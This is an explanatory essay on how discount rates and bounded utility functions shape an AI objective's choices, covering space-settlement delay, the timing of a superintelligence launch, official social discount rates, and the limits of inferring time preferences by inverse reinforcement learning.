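Both methods above also limit how much bad things can lower the agent's utility. A designer needs this limit to protect the agent from muggers who make threats, but near the limit, further suffering barely lowers the agent's utility.

Suppose a future contains 99 units of bad and nothing good, and scores −0.99. Adding any amount of suffering can lower the score by no more than 0.01. If the designer caps goods and bads separately, the agent would accept any amount of further suffering in return for slightly more than a hundredth of a unit of good. If the designer aggregates them jointly, the agent would accept a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of unlimited further suffering and a 2 per cent chance of enough good to cancel the original 99 units. Moorhouse and MacAskill think conclusions like these make any meaningful lower bound implausible.

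Leaving out the floor causes the opposite problem. The exponential curve has no floor and falls ever more steeply below zero. With k at 100 billion, a future whose net suffering is as large as the wellbeing of a trillion good lives scores about −22,000, while the best possible future scores 1. A chance of more than about one in 22,000 of that much suffering would make the agent prefer extinction, even if the future were otherwise certain to be as good as possible.

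A straight line below zero is less extreme. The same suffering would score −10, and the agent would prefer extinction only if the chance of that suffering were above one in 11. But suffering 100 million times greater would score −1 billion, and the agent would then prefer extinction even if the chance were only about one in a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that joint aggregation with no floor, or a very low one, may favour extinction in this way.

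A designer could set the floor much further from zero than the ceiling, for example at −1,000 with a ceiling of 1. The agent would then prefer extinction to an otherwise perfect future that had more than about a one in 1,000 chance of falling to the floor. Once suffering had lowered the score to −999, the agent would still accept any amount of further suffering for a chance of slightly over one in 1,000 of returning to zero.

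## What delayed space settlement costs under different objectives

A future with 10³⁶ lives is possible only if people settle other star systems. An agent that plans for such a future has to decide how soon to begin settling them and how much danger to accept to begin sooner.

### Lives lost to delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

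Bostrom converts this loss per century to about 10²⁹ lives a second. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the figure should be closer to 3 × 10²⁸. A more cautious estimate, based only on biological humans at 10 billion per star, is about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second.

These numbers seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress, but Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our decisions can probably change the starting date only by years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, would lose nearly everything. If the resources last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of them, as much in expectation as one extra percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point reduction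 in that risk worth a delay of over 10 million years. (The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that many writers now use the phrase for the cost of extinction, though Bostrom's paper is about the cost of delay.)

The lives-per-second figures also assume that a civilisation that starts later cannot also finish later. This holds for starlight, which nobody can collect after it has escaped. But Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. Dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that learned to do this would lose little from the starlight that escaped before it arrived, though it would still lose the galaxies that had moved out of reach.

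### The shrinking reachable universe

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light years away. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the limit at 16.6 billion. Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies lie within this distance. The radius shrinks by about one light year a year, so each year roughly one part in 5 billion of the volume, or three galaxies, moves out of reach.

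A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, a billion years about 20 per cent, and 10 billion years about 80 per cent. After 150 billion years, people could reach only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together. On these figures, losing 1 per cent would take about 50 million years, five times Bostrom's minimum.

Travel speed makes more difference than the starting date. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how many galaxies self-copying probes could reach.

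| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million |
| 80% | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.13 billion |

Armstrong and Sandberg count fewer reachable galaxies than Ord, partly because they include only bright galaxies and assume that the probes slow down as space expands. Going from 50 to 80 per cent of light speed multiplies the number of galaxies by more than six, so a total utilitarian would gladly wait a million years for the faster probes. An advanced civilisation could easily power the launch, which they estimate would take about six hours of the sun's output.

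All these estimates assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord explains that the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear if dark energy changed enough for the acceleration to stop. If dark energy grew stronger over time, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation would have less time.

### Discounting the expansion

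Suppose settlers spread in every direction at a fixed speed, and the wellbeing in each year is proportional to the volume they have settled. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, year t after the launch contributes an amount proportional to

t³ × 1.02⁻ᵗ

The yearly contribution peaks after 150 years, when the volume's growth rate falls to the discount rate. The share of the total that comes after year T is

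e⁻ˣ(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6)

where x is T × ln 1.02, or about T/50.

| Years since launch | Share of the discounted total reached by then |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 56% |
| 500 | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9996% |

These shares don't depend on how fast settlers travel, because a higher speed would multiply every year's value by the same factor. Even at close to the speed of light, settlers would travel less than 1,000 light years in the first 1,000 years, about 1 per cent of the width of the Milky Way.

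The nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group is about 6 million light years away, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, a life there would be weighted at about 1 divided by a number with 51,600 zeros. Filling all 20 billion galaxies with a trillion trillion people each would cancel fewer than 40 of those zeros. The agent would not use one second of the sun's output on the probes, let alone six hours. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the divisor would still have about 2,600 zeros. Even at light speed, settlers would need 30 billion years to reach half the galaxies on Ord's list. For lives at that date to keep a third of their full weight, the discount rate would have to be about one part in 30 billion a year.

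The agent could still care a great deal about settling the solar system. Greaves and MacAskill note that this would give people over two billion times as much sunlight as the Earth receives, and settlers could begin to use it within a discounter's effective horizon.

Discounting also affects when an agent uses its resources. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe cools as it expands. Ord calculates that a civilisation that waited 500 billion years could do up to a trillion times as much computing with the same energy, though he doubts that hardware could work at such temperatures and notes that other researchers question the idea. An undiscounted agent that valued digital lives might therefore store its energy and run them later. An agent that discounted the future by more than about one part in 18 billion a year would do better to run them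 now.

### Trading safety for speed

Suppose an agent can start settlement now, with an extra probability p of extinction, or wait a year and avoid that risk. Let W be the value of the whole future if settlement starts now and succeeds, and let d be the share of W lost by waiting a year. Starting now is worth (1 − p)W and waiting is worth (1 − d)W, so the agent starts now if p is below d. At a 2 per cent discount rate, d is 1 − 1/1.02, or 1.96 per cent.

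| Objective | Risk accepted to start a year sooner | Delay accepted to cut risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing, discounted at 2% a year | 1.96 percentage points | 6 months |
| Total wellbeing, discounted at 0.1% a year | 0.1 percentage points | 10 years |
| Undiscounted total, Bostrom's figure | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Undiscounted total, Ord's figure | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
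| Bounded and nearly satisfied | 1 in 5 trillion | Over 10 billion years |

The last row uses the curve n/(n + k) with 1,000k future lives, which puts the agent's utility within 0.1 per cent of its limit. This agent would give up 91 per cent of those lives to avoid one percentage point of extinction risk. It is willing to delay settlement that long because its utility is so near the limit. If k were much larger and the number of lives stayed the same, it would make the same choices as an agent with the undiscounted total view.

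An agent with a bounded objective is still impatient if the objective also discounts. Suppose the capped yearly reward N/(N + 10 billion) is again discounted at 2 per cent, and settlement would immediately raise it from today's 0.44 to its limit of 1. The agent would accept a risk of about 1.1 percentage points to start settlement a year sooner.

Bostrom remarks that some discounting would not change the conclusion that delaying space settlement wastes an enormous amount of value. This holds even at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, if a settled star can support as many minds as he supposes. The case for putting safety ahead of speed is much more sensitive to the rate, because at 2 per cent a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk justifies only six months of delay.

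The 1.96 figure slightly overstates the risk that the discounting agent would accept to settle space a year sooner, because it leaves out the value of ordinary life during the year of waiting. Suppose the present population is worth one unit a year and each settled star adds another unit a year. If settlers travel at a tenth of light speed and there is one star per 250 cubic light years, the discounted future is worth about 700 units. The year of waiting is worth one unit, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 1.8 percentage points. If settlement added no value beyond that of life on Earth, the future would be worth 51 units and the agent would accept no risk to settle sooner.

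A fixed end date can make an agent hurry even more. Without discounting, the value of settlement under the cube rule is proportional to the fourth power of the time left. With 100 years left, a year's delay loses 3.9 per cent of that value. With 20 years left, it loses 18.5 per cent, so the agent would accept more danger to avoid a delay as the end date approached.

### When to launch advanced AI

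The same trade-off arises with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which could speed up both medicine and space settlement but might also kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when a launch would be best for people already alive. In the basic model, people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. Discounting future years at 3 per cent lowers this limit to 44 per cent.

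People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), ρ the discount rate, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If life after a launch is q times as good as life now, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

[(m₀ + ρ) − (m₁ + ρ)/q] / (m₀ + ρ + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The formula gives these waiting times.

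| Discount rate | Wait if later life is equally good | Wait if later life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 4.1 years |

If a launch only makes life longer, discounting favours waiting, because the extra centuries lose most of their weight while death in the near future still counts nearly as much. If it also makes life much better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because every year of waiting postpones the improvement. Bostrom finds the same reversal. With the risk and safety rates used here, the switch happens once life after the launch is about 1.23 times as good as life now.

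Bostrom also considers people for whom each extra year of life adds less value than the one before, and finds that they should wait somewhat longer. In a more detailed model, safety work goes fastest just after researchers have a complete system to study, so the best plan is often to develop that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. A decision maker who discounts hyperbolically might extend such a pause forever by deciding at each launch date that it is too soon to launch.

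These results leave out everyone not yet born. According to the introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom planned a second analysis aimed at reducing existential risk, but set it aside and may never do it. In a reply in the discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not endorse the focus on existing people all things considered.

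The calculation is different for future generations, because a person's death from old age does not end humanity. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the yearly risk from other dangers. A discount rate has the same effect on timing as an increase in that yearly risk. Suppose nearly all value comes after a successful launch, other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and AI risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year. Without discounting, the agent waits about 38 years, until the AI risk is 0.9 per cent. At a 2 per cent discount rate, it waits only 10 years and accepts an AI risk of 17 per cent.

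That is close to the 9.1 years in the table for an undiscounted objective that counts only existing people, assuming life will become ten times as good. People now die at 2.5 per cent a year, which has much the same effect in the formula as a discount rate. Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that concern for existing people is a reason for speed, because they must live long enough to benefit.

### If settlement is harmful or badly shared

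Uncertainty about how many people a galaxy could support does not change the table's rates for the undiscounted total view, because that number multiplies both sides of the trade. Uncertainty about whether settlement is good at all matters much more. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* observes that, on some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, widespread settlement would be a catastrophe and it would be better to leave most of the universe as a nature reserve. An agent with such a view would count delay as a benefit.

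Other objectives give little value to settling space beyond some point. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers civilisations that value staying in contact. They would gain little from settling beyond the largest cluster of galaxies that gravity can hold together, since the expansion of the universe eventually separates everything else. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* calculates that if settlers travel faster than about 26 per cent of light speed, more than half of the volume they finally occupy will be too far away ever to send a signal home.

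Rushing to settle space could also determine who owns its resources. Forethought expects the first periods of settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. If claims go to whoever arrives first, a few people might control nearly all of them. Dividing the resources equally among everyone alive at the time, with little chance to trade, could leave a large share with people who waste it or use it for harm.

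If further deliberation would make the eventual use of these resources 1 per cent better, then by Ord's figures an agent with an undiscounted total view would wait about 50 million years for it, while an agent that discounts at 2 per cent a year would wait six months. The long wait makes sense only if nobody else will claim the resources in the meantime. If less patient rivals could claim them, the patient agent might lose nearly everything by waiting, and it would need an enforceable agreement with them before it could safely deliberate.

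## Choosing a discount rate: observed behaviour or ethical argument

An agent's discount rate can determine whether it would be willing to delay space settlement by six months or by 50 million years for the same benefit. People choosing a rate can base it on the returns that investors accept in markets or derive it from ethical principles.

### The Ramsey formula

Suppose a government pays for a project by reducing what people consume today. The social discount rate, as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen explains in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, is the lowest riskless return that makes the project worth doing. Economists usually calculate it with the Ramsey formula:

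r = δ + ηg

As before, δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra pound adds half as much to the welfare of someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose people give up one pound now and receive 1 + r pounds next year. By then they are richer, so each pound adds less wellbeing, by a factor of (1+g)^η. The objective also divides next year's wellbeing by 1 + δ. The exchange breaks even when

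1 + r = (1+δ)(1+g)^η

and for small rates the right-hand side is close to 1 + δ + ηg.

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, calculate an example discount rate for the British government. They set δ at 0.5 per cent, g at 1.5 per cent and η at 1.25, which gives 2.375 per cent. They then subtract half a percentage point, because the chance of an economic disaster makes savings more valuable, to get 1.875 per cent.

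Without that subtraction, people a century from now would be 4.4 times as rich as people today, and an extra pound would benefit each of them 16 per cent as much as it would someone today. Pure time preference would reduce the weight on their wellbeing to 61 per cent. Together, these give their extra pound about 9 per cent of the weight of a pound today. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that they will be richer, and that part would vanish if they were not.

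This kind of calculation suits only small changes in a person's wealth. Suppose people a century from now would have 4.4 units each, and a disaster takes 4 of them. With η at 1.25, their loss of wellbeing is about 3.5 times what we would get by multiplying the value of one unit by four. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a standard rate for the largest projects, which may change the growth rate that the formula takes as given.

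The formula also can't determine whether extra people should exist. Two plans could give everyone the same consumption but lead to 10 billion people in 2150 under one and 20 billion under the other. Consumption per person grows at the same rate in both, so r is the same. Before the additional 10 billion lives can enter the discounting calculation, somebody has to use a population axiology to decide whether they are a benefit and, if so, how large.

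### Markets as evidence

Economists who favour the descriptive approach want the discount rate to match the returns that people actually earn and accept, mainly because money spent on a public project could be invested elsewhere. If a private investment would return more than the project, choosing the project leaves our descendants poorer, provided that somebody would otherwise make the investment and pass on the proceeds. Until 2003, according to HM Treasury, Britain based its official rate on what funds would have earned if left in the private sector.

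William Nordhaus, an economist who models climate policy, is the best-known defender of this approach. He uses a δ of 1.5 per cent. He thinks Nicholas Stern's much lower figure reflects one philosophical tradition, British utilitarianism, and says Stern has adopted "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner".

The prescriptive approach starts from how much later people's wellbeing ought to count. Frank Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount enjoyments merely because they come later. Stern agrees, and his δ of 0.1 per cent is only the allowance for extinction described earlier. A life a century from now has 90 per cent of full weight at Stern's δ and 23 per cent at Nordhaus's. For a life 500 years from now, the weights are 61 per cent and 1/1,710. Mogensen points out that utilitarians are not alone in supporting a low δ, since John Rawls, their most prominent critic,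 also rejected pure time preference.

Even someone who accepts the descriptive approach cannot read δ directly from a market, because the same return is consistent with different degrees of impatience, depending on η. If the observed return is 4 per cent and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, δ is 2 per cent when η is 1, 1 per cent when η is 1.5, and zero when η is 2.

Market rates also move for reasons that have nothing to do with future generations. In June 2026, British government bonds paid between 1.7 and 2.2 per cent above inflation, depending on their maturity. For years before that, yields had been well below the official riskless rate, partly because central banks were buying bonds, according to Freeman and Groom. An AI system that took its discount factor from bond yields then would have given unborn people more weight because of those purchases. The longest yield that Freeman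 and Groom list is for 40 years, so there is no market price for a benefit two centuries away. CETEx, a research centre that made a submission to the British review, adds that market rates are reliable only under perfect competition, and that climate change and the loss of nature are signs of widespread market failure.

At present the two approaches give nearly the same discount rate for goods. Freeman and Groom compare their 1.875 per cent with bond yields, surveys and other countries' guidance, and recommend a riskless rate of 2 per cent. But people who agree about r can still disagree about δ. If δ were zero and η were 1.5, both within the ranges Freeman and Groom consider plausible, their calculation would give 1.75 per cent instead of 1.875. That difference hardly matters for a new road. But for an AI system whose reward already measures wellbeing, δ is the only part of the formula that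 applies. A life a thousand years from now would then have full weight if δ were zero, but less than 1 per cent of that weight if δ were 0.5 per cent.

### Parfit's case against pure time preference

In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that a difference in timing has no moral importance in itself. The usual reasons for discounting concern things like risk or wealth, which only roughly correlate with time, and Parfit advises counting those things directly. For example, predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, but their reliability does not fall by the same percentage every year. Later people may be richer, but a fixed rate would also discount the losses of any who are not.

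He treats the argument from investment returns in the same way. If an airport destroyed beautiful countryside, people would lose the enjoyment of it in every later year. Nobody can invest that enjoyment, so the return on capital is no reason to give the later losses less weight.

Suppose a policy will cause some children to be born with deformities, and the government intends to compensate them. At 10 per cent interest, it can cover a case that occurs in 20 years by setting aside about 15 per cent of the compensation today. This is a reason to worry less about the cost of compensation, but it does not make the deformity any less bad. If no one will actually pay the compensation, the reason no longer applies, and a planner who had included it in a discount rate might not notice.

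Parfit returned to the subject with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). For a designer, the argument implies putting risk, growth and investment into the system's model of the world and leaving δ at zero.

### How much the present would have to give up

A δ of zero may demand too much of people alive today. Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference the present generation should save at least two thirds of its income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain".

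A simple model gives the same fraction. It assumes that all income comes from investments that earn a constant return r, and that people save a share s of it. Consumption then grows at the rate s × r. Putting this into the Ramsey formula with δ at zero gives r = η × s × r, so s = 1/η. With η at 1.5, people should save two thirds of their income, whatever the return. If δ is instead 1.5 per cent and r is 5 per cent, the share falls to 47 per cent.

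Raising η also lowers the share people should save, to a third when η is 3 and there is no pure time preference. The sacrifice is smaller because later people will be richer, though their wellbeing still counts in full. An η of 3 may not be believable, since Freeman and Groom put the likely range for Britain at 1 to 1.5.

Parfit thinks the worry is real but discounting is the wrong answer to it. If no generation has a duty to make more than a certain sacrifice, a planner can limit the sacrifice directly. Suppose we can prevent only one of two catastrophes. One would harm a million people in 50 years, and the other would harm five million equally badly in 200 years. Preventing either would require the same sacrifice from us, yet at a δ of 2 per cent, the harm to the million counts almost four times as much as the harm to the five million.

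Joseph Heath disagrees with philosophers' near-consensus on a rate of zero. In *Climate Ethics* (2017), he argues that a zero rate, taken literally, has absurd or extremely radical implications, and that the standard arguments against time preference are weaker than most philosophers suppose. His arguments support permitting some positive rate, but they would not determine which one a designer should choose. The implausible implications of a zero rate might equally be a reason to limit sacrifices, as Parfit suggests.

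### Children, grandchildren and strangers

Stern once described partiality towards nearer generations as the only ethical argument for a positive δ that is somewhat persuasive. Most of us think it is acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers, and a little less about grandchildren than about children. If concern fades in this way with each generation, later people receive less weight.

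Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict severe harm, and that a discount based on kinship should level off, because the sixth generation matters to us almost as much as the fifth.

Mogensen rejects the first. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it towards one, it surely matters whether the one is your child. He accepts that the discount must level off, but does not think this defeats the argument. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, and that basic concern remains after the addition has faded, so we should never value a descendant less than a stranger alive today. A constant δ of 1.5 per cent breaks this rule unless we would put one of ourselves ahead of 1,710 strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty.

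Mogensen suggests that, leaving extinction risk aside, the weight on later people should never fall below about 1/500. A constant rate of 1.5 per cent would reach that weight after 417 years. Greaves and MacAskill's most modest scenario has 10¹⁴ future lives. At 1/500 each, these would together count for as much as 200 billion present lives, 25 times today's population. Mogensen therefore concedes that his view does not avoid requiring large sacrifices.

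Someone in a rich country may also be no more closely related to poor people abroad today than to those living a century from now, in which case kinship gives no reason to favour the earlier group. Mogensen replies that humanity as a group can have reasons that no member has alone. Suppose two parents can save two of three drowning people only by acting together, and each has a child in the water. Together they have most reason to save both children, although neither has a special reason to save the other's child. Similarly, the present generation as a whole may have reason to favour the next one, which consists of its children.

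The argument is awkward to apply to an AI system, which has no descendants and would have to rely on the attachments of the people it serves. A system that acts for one family could favour that family's grandchildren over other people's, but it would have no grounds for discounting everyone born later. A system that acts for all of humanity could use Mogensen's collective version of the argument.

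Even then, much of this partiality is optional. A parent may buy a child an expensive present instead of giving the money to charity, but does not have to. Mogensen thinks morality requires some favouritism towards closer relatives, though far less than it permits. If a designer writes the full permitted amount into an objective, the system will always apply it, even when the people it acts for might have preferred less.

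### Expert opinion and official rates

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists. The median recommendation for the riskless social discount rate was 2 per cent, and more than three quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. They disagreed more about the rate of pure time preference, δ. The most common answer was zero, the median 0.5 per cent, the mean 1.1 per cent and the highest 8 per cent. Most experts recommended a discount rate different from the one the Ramsey formula gives with their own parameter values.

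Britain's official rate was 3.5 per cent until October 2026. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) calculates it as the sum of a δ of 0.5 per cent, 1 per cent for catastrophic and systemic risk, and 2 per cent for growth, with η at 1. The rate falls to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent for years 76 to 125, for the reason Weitzman gave.

The Treasury announced in September 2026 that the headline rate would fall to 3 per cent (Parashuraman, Reuters). It updated its appraisal manual, *The Green Book*, on 28 October. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

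The United States has changed course twice. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on the costs and benefits of regulations, agencies had to use both a 3 per cent rate for effects on consumption and a 7 per cent rate for effects on investment. In November 2023 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced both with a default of 2 per cent. The calculation in OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) is thoroughly descriptive. Government bonds had paid an average of 1.7 per cent above inflation over 30 years, and OMB added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation. The revised circular also set gradually lower rates for distant effects, down to 1.1 per cent, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

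The revision did not last. Executive Order 14192, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, revoked it and restored the 2003 circular. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates OMB's reversal to February 2025. (OMB also publishes discount rates every year for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, but its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) excludes regulatory analysis.)

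| Guidance | Rate | Value today of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, in force again since 2025 | 7% | 1,150 |
| US, 2003 version, in force again since 2025 | 3% | 52,000 |
| US, 2023 version, default rate throughout | 2% | 138,000 |
| UK, until October 2026 | 3.5%, declining to 2.5% | 51,000 |
| UK, as Freeman and Groom recommended | 3%, declining to 2.25% | 78,000 |

Under the restored American guidance, a benefit a century from now is worth 45 times as much at the lower of the two prescribed discount rates as at the higher.

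### Borrowing a rate for an AI objective

Copying one of these rates would be a mistake if the designer's reward measures wellbeing. The new British rate of 3 per cent consists mostly of allowances for growth and for the riskiness of projects, and only 0.5 percentage points of Freeman and Groom's calculation are pure time preference. A life a century from now gets 5 per cent of full weight at a rate of 3 per cent, compared with 61 per cent at 0.5 per cent.

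The Treasury made this distinction in its February guidance, which discounted effects on life and health at 1.5 per cent instead of 3.5, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. The lower rate still includes the 1 per cent allowance for risk, so a designer who used it would count that risk twice if the system's model already predicted catastrophes.

Official rates are also meant for limited purposes. The British guidance warns that its rate may not suit projects that affect people in other countries, where growth and risk differ. For periods longer than 125 years, Freeman and Groom would drop standard rates and analyse the effects on welfare directly, because tiny errors in the rate compound into huge differences. They would not rely on ordinary discounting for irreversible outcomes such as extinction either. They want the rate reviewed at least every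 five years, but a review cannot undo a permanent allocation of land or other star systems that an AI system has already made.

Market rates leave out the preferences of people not yet born. Their absence is not evidence that they would accept a low weight on their interests. Market rates also give wealthier people more influence, since someone with a million pounds in bonds affects the yield far more than someone with no savings.

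But a designer who picks a discount rate of zero also overrides people's preferences. If most living people care less about the distant future, a system that treats all generations alike will take more from them than they would have chosen to give. Some writers conclude that a democratic government should discount because its voters do. Parfit separates the question of whether a community is justified in caring less about later people from the question of whether its government should overrule it if it is not justified. A vote might settle the second question without settling the first. A private company that sets δ for everyone cannot appeal to a vote on either question.

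The February version of the British Treasury's guidance required officials to repeat the calculation with δ at zero for projects lasting more than 50 years, which kept the ethical choice visible. This raises the weight of a benefit at year 125 from 2.7 to 4.6 per cent, and the difference between the two results shows how much weight pure time preference shifts from later people to present ones. Freeman and Groom would drop this test and have officials report the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An AI system could likewise list what each plan would give to or take from each generation before anyone applies a discount rate.

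## Inferring people's time preferences from what they do

A designer could have an AI system infer people's attitudes to time from what they do, instead of taking a discount rate from markets or ethical argument. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The system guesses a reward function, calculates how someone with those rewards would act, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the guess.

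*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces inverse reinforcement learning to a paper that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. Economists developed a similar method, dynamic discrete choice, to predict how people would respond to new taxes and other policies. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, in Google Maps, used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

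### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a woman can often spend a free evening at either a concert, which is worth 10 units to her, or a class that might help her next year. She usually chooses the concert, and at least three explanations fit that choice.

| Her yearly γ | Enjoyment of the class itself | Benefit next year | Value of the class to her today | Its value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
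| 0.4 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 19.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is true. Most models assume that people sometimes pick the worse option, but less often when the gap in value is larger. The gap is 2 units under all three explanations, so the usual formula predicts that she goes to the concert on about 88 per cent of evenings in each case. Yet a system that advised her using a γ of 0.99 would recommend the class under the first explanation and the concert under the other two.

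Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove a general version of this result. For any discount factor, any distribution for the random influences on people's choices, and any utilities for one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the observed choices. The choices alone are therefore not evidence for one discount factor over another. They also cite a proof by Charles Manski that such data always fit someone who ignores the future completely, like the woman in the last row.

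Researchers therefore often assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95 (Abbring and Daljord, 2018, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*). The alternative is to find something that changes people's future rewards but not their current ones. For example, one study of games consoles used changes in the expected quality of future releases. In the concert example, suppose a sponsor promises everyone who takes the class a bonus next year that is worth 5 units to them. The class is then worth 10 to the woman in the first row, who becomes indifferent, and 12 to the woman in the second, who switches to the class. The woman in the third row ignores the bonus.

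Abbring and Daljord show that one such comparison generally narrows the discount factor to a few possible values but may not single one out. In longer problems, the value of the future depends on γ in a more complicated way than in this example, so several values of γ can solve the same equation. The researcher must also assume that the change left current rewards unchanged, which the data can sometimes contradict but cannot establish.

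Present bias adds a second unknown, because people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiply all future rewards by an extra factor β. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) finds that researchers can estimate the product βγ precisely but have trouble separating its two parts. If β is 0.7 and γ is 0.95, a reward one step away has a weight of 0.665, and swapping the two values leaves that weight unchanged. But the swap reduces the weight of a reward ten steps away from 0.42 to 0.03. A small error in separating β from γ can therefore greatly change how much the distant future appears to matter.

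Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for direct signs of present bias, such as preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer, or a willingness to restrict one's own later choices for no immediate benefit.

### What would a more patient version of the person do?

A system that wants to correct someone's impatience needs to know what the person would choose without it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows why this is difficult, using a gym as an example. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, ½ and ⅓.

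Before the person joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person joins and never exercises, a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join, and a committed person joins and exercises.

Suppose a system sees a sophisticated person who doesn't join. A sophisticated person who finds exercise only slightly unpleasant, at −1, but gets no benefit from it would behave the same way. Exercising is worth −1 to both of them at the gym door, so both would go home and, knowing this, they don't join. But without discounting, the first would gain 13 units from joining and exercising, while the second would lose 2. The system cannot tell from their behaviour which of them it should encourage.

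Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps. Neither more data nor knowing exactly how the person discounts solves it. Whenever the person and the patient version give the next step different relative weights, some other reward function fits the behaviour equally well but implies a different best plan for the patient version. That reward function may be implausible. In the gym example, anyone who knows that exercise is healthy can reject the second explanation, but that knowledge comes from medicine, not from watching the person.

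Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make a more general argument. They describe a person by a reward function, which captures what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So a system that knew exactly how someone would act in every situation would still have no evidence about what they wanted. Whatever it did on their behalf, it could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

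Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that the person only ever wants to do whatever they are doing at that moment. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same complexity, on which the person wants the reverse and is reliably bad at getting it. (How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language used to write it down, so they argue for this only in "reasonable" languages.)

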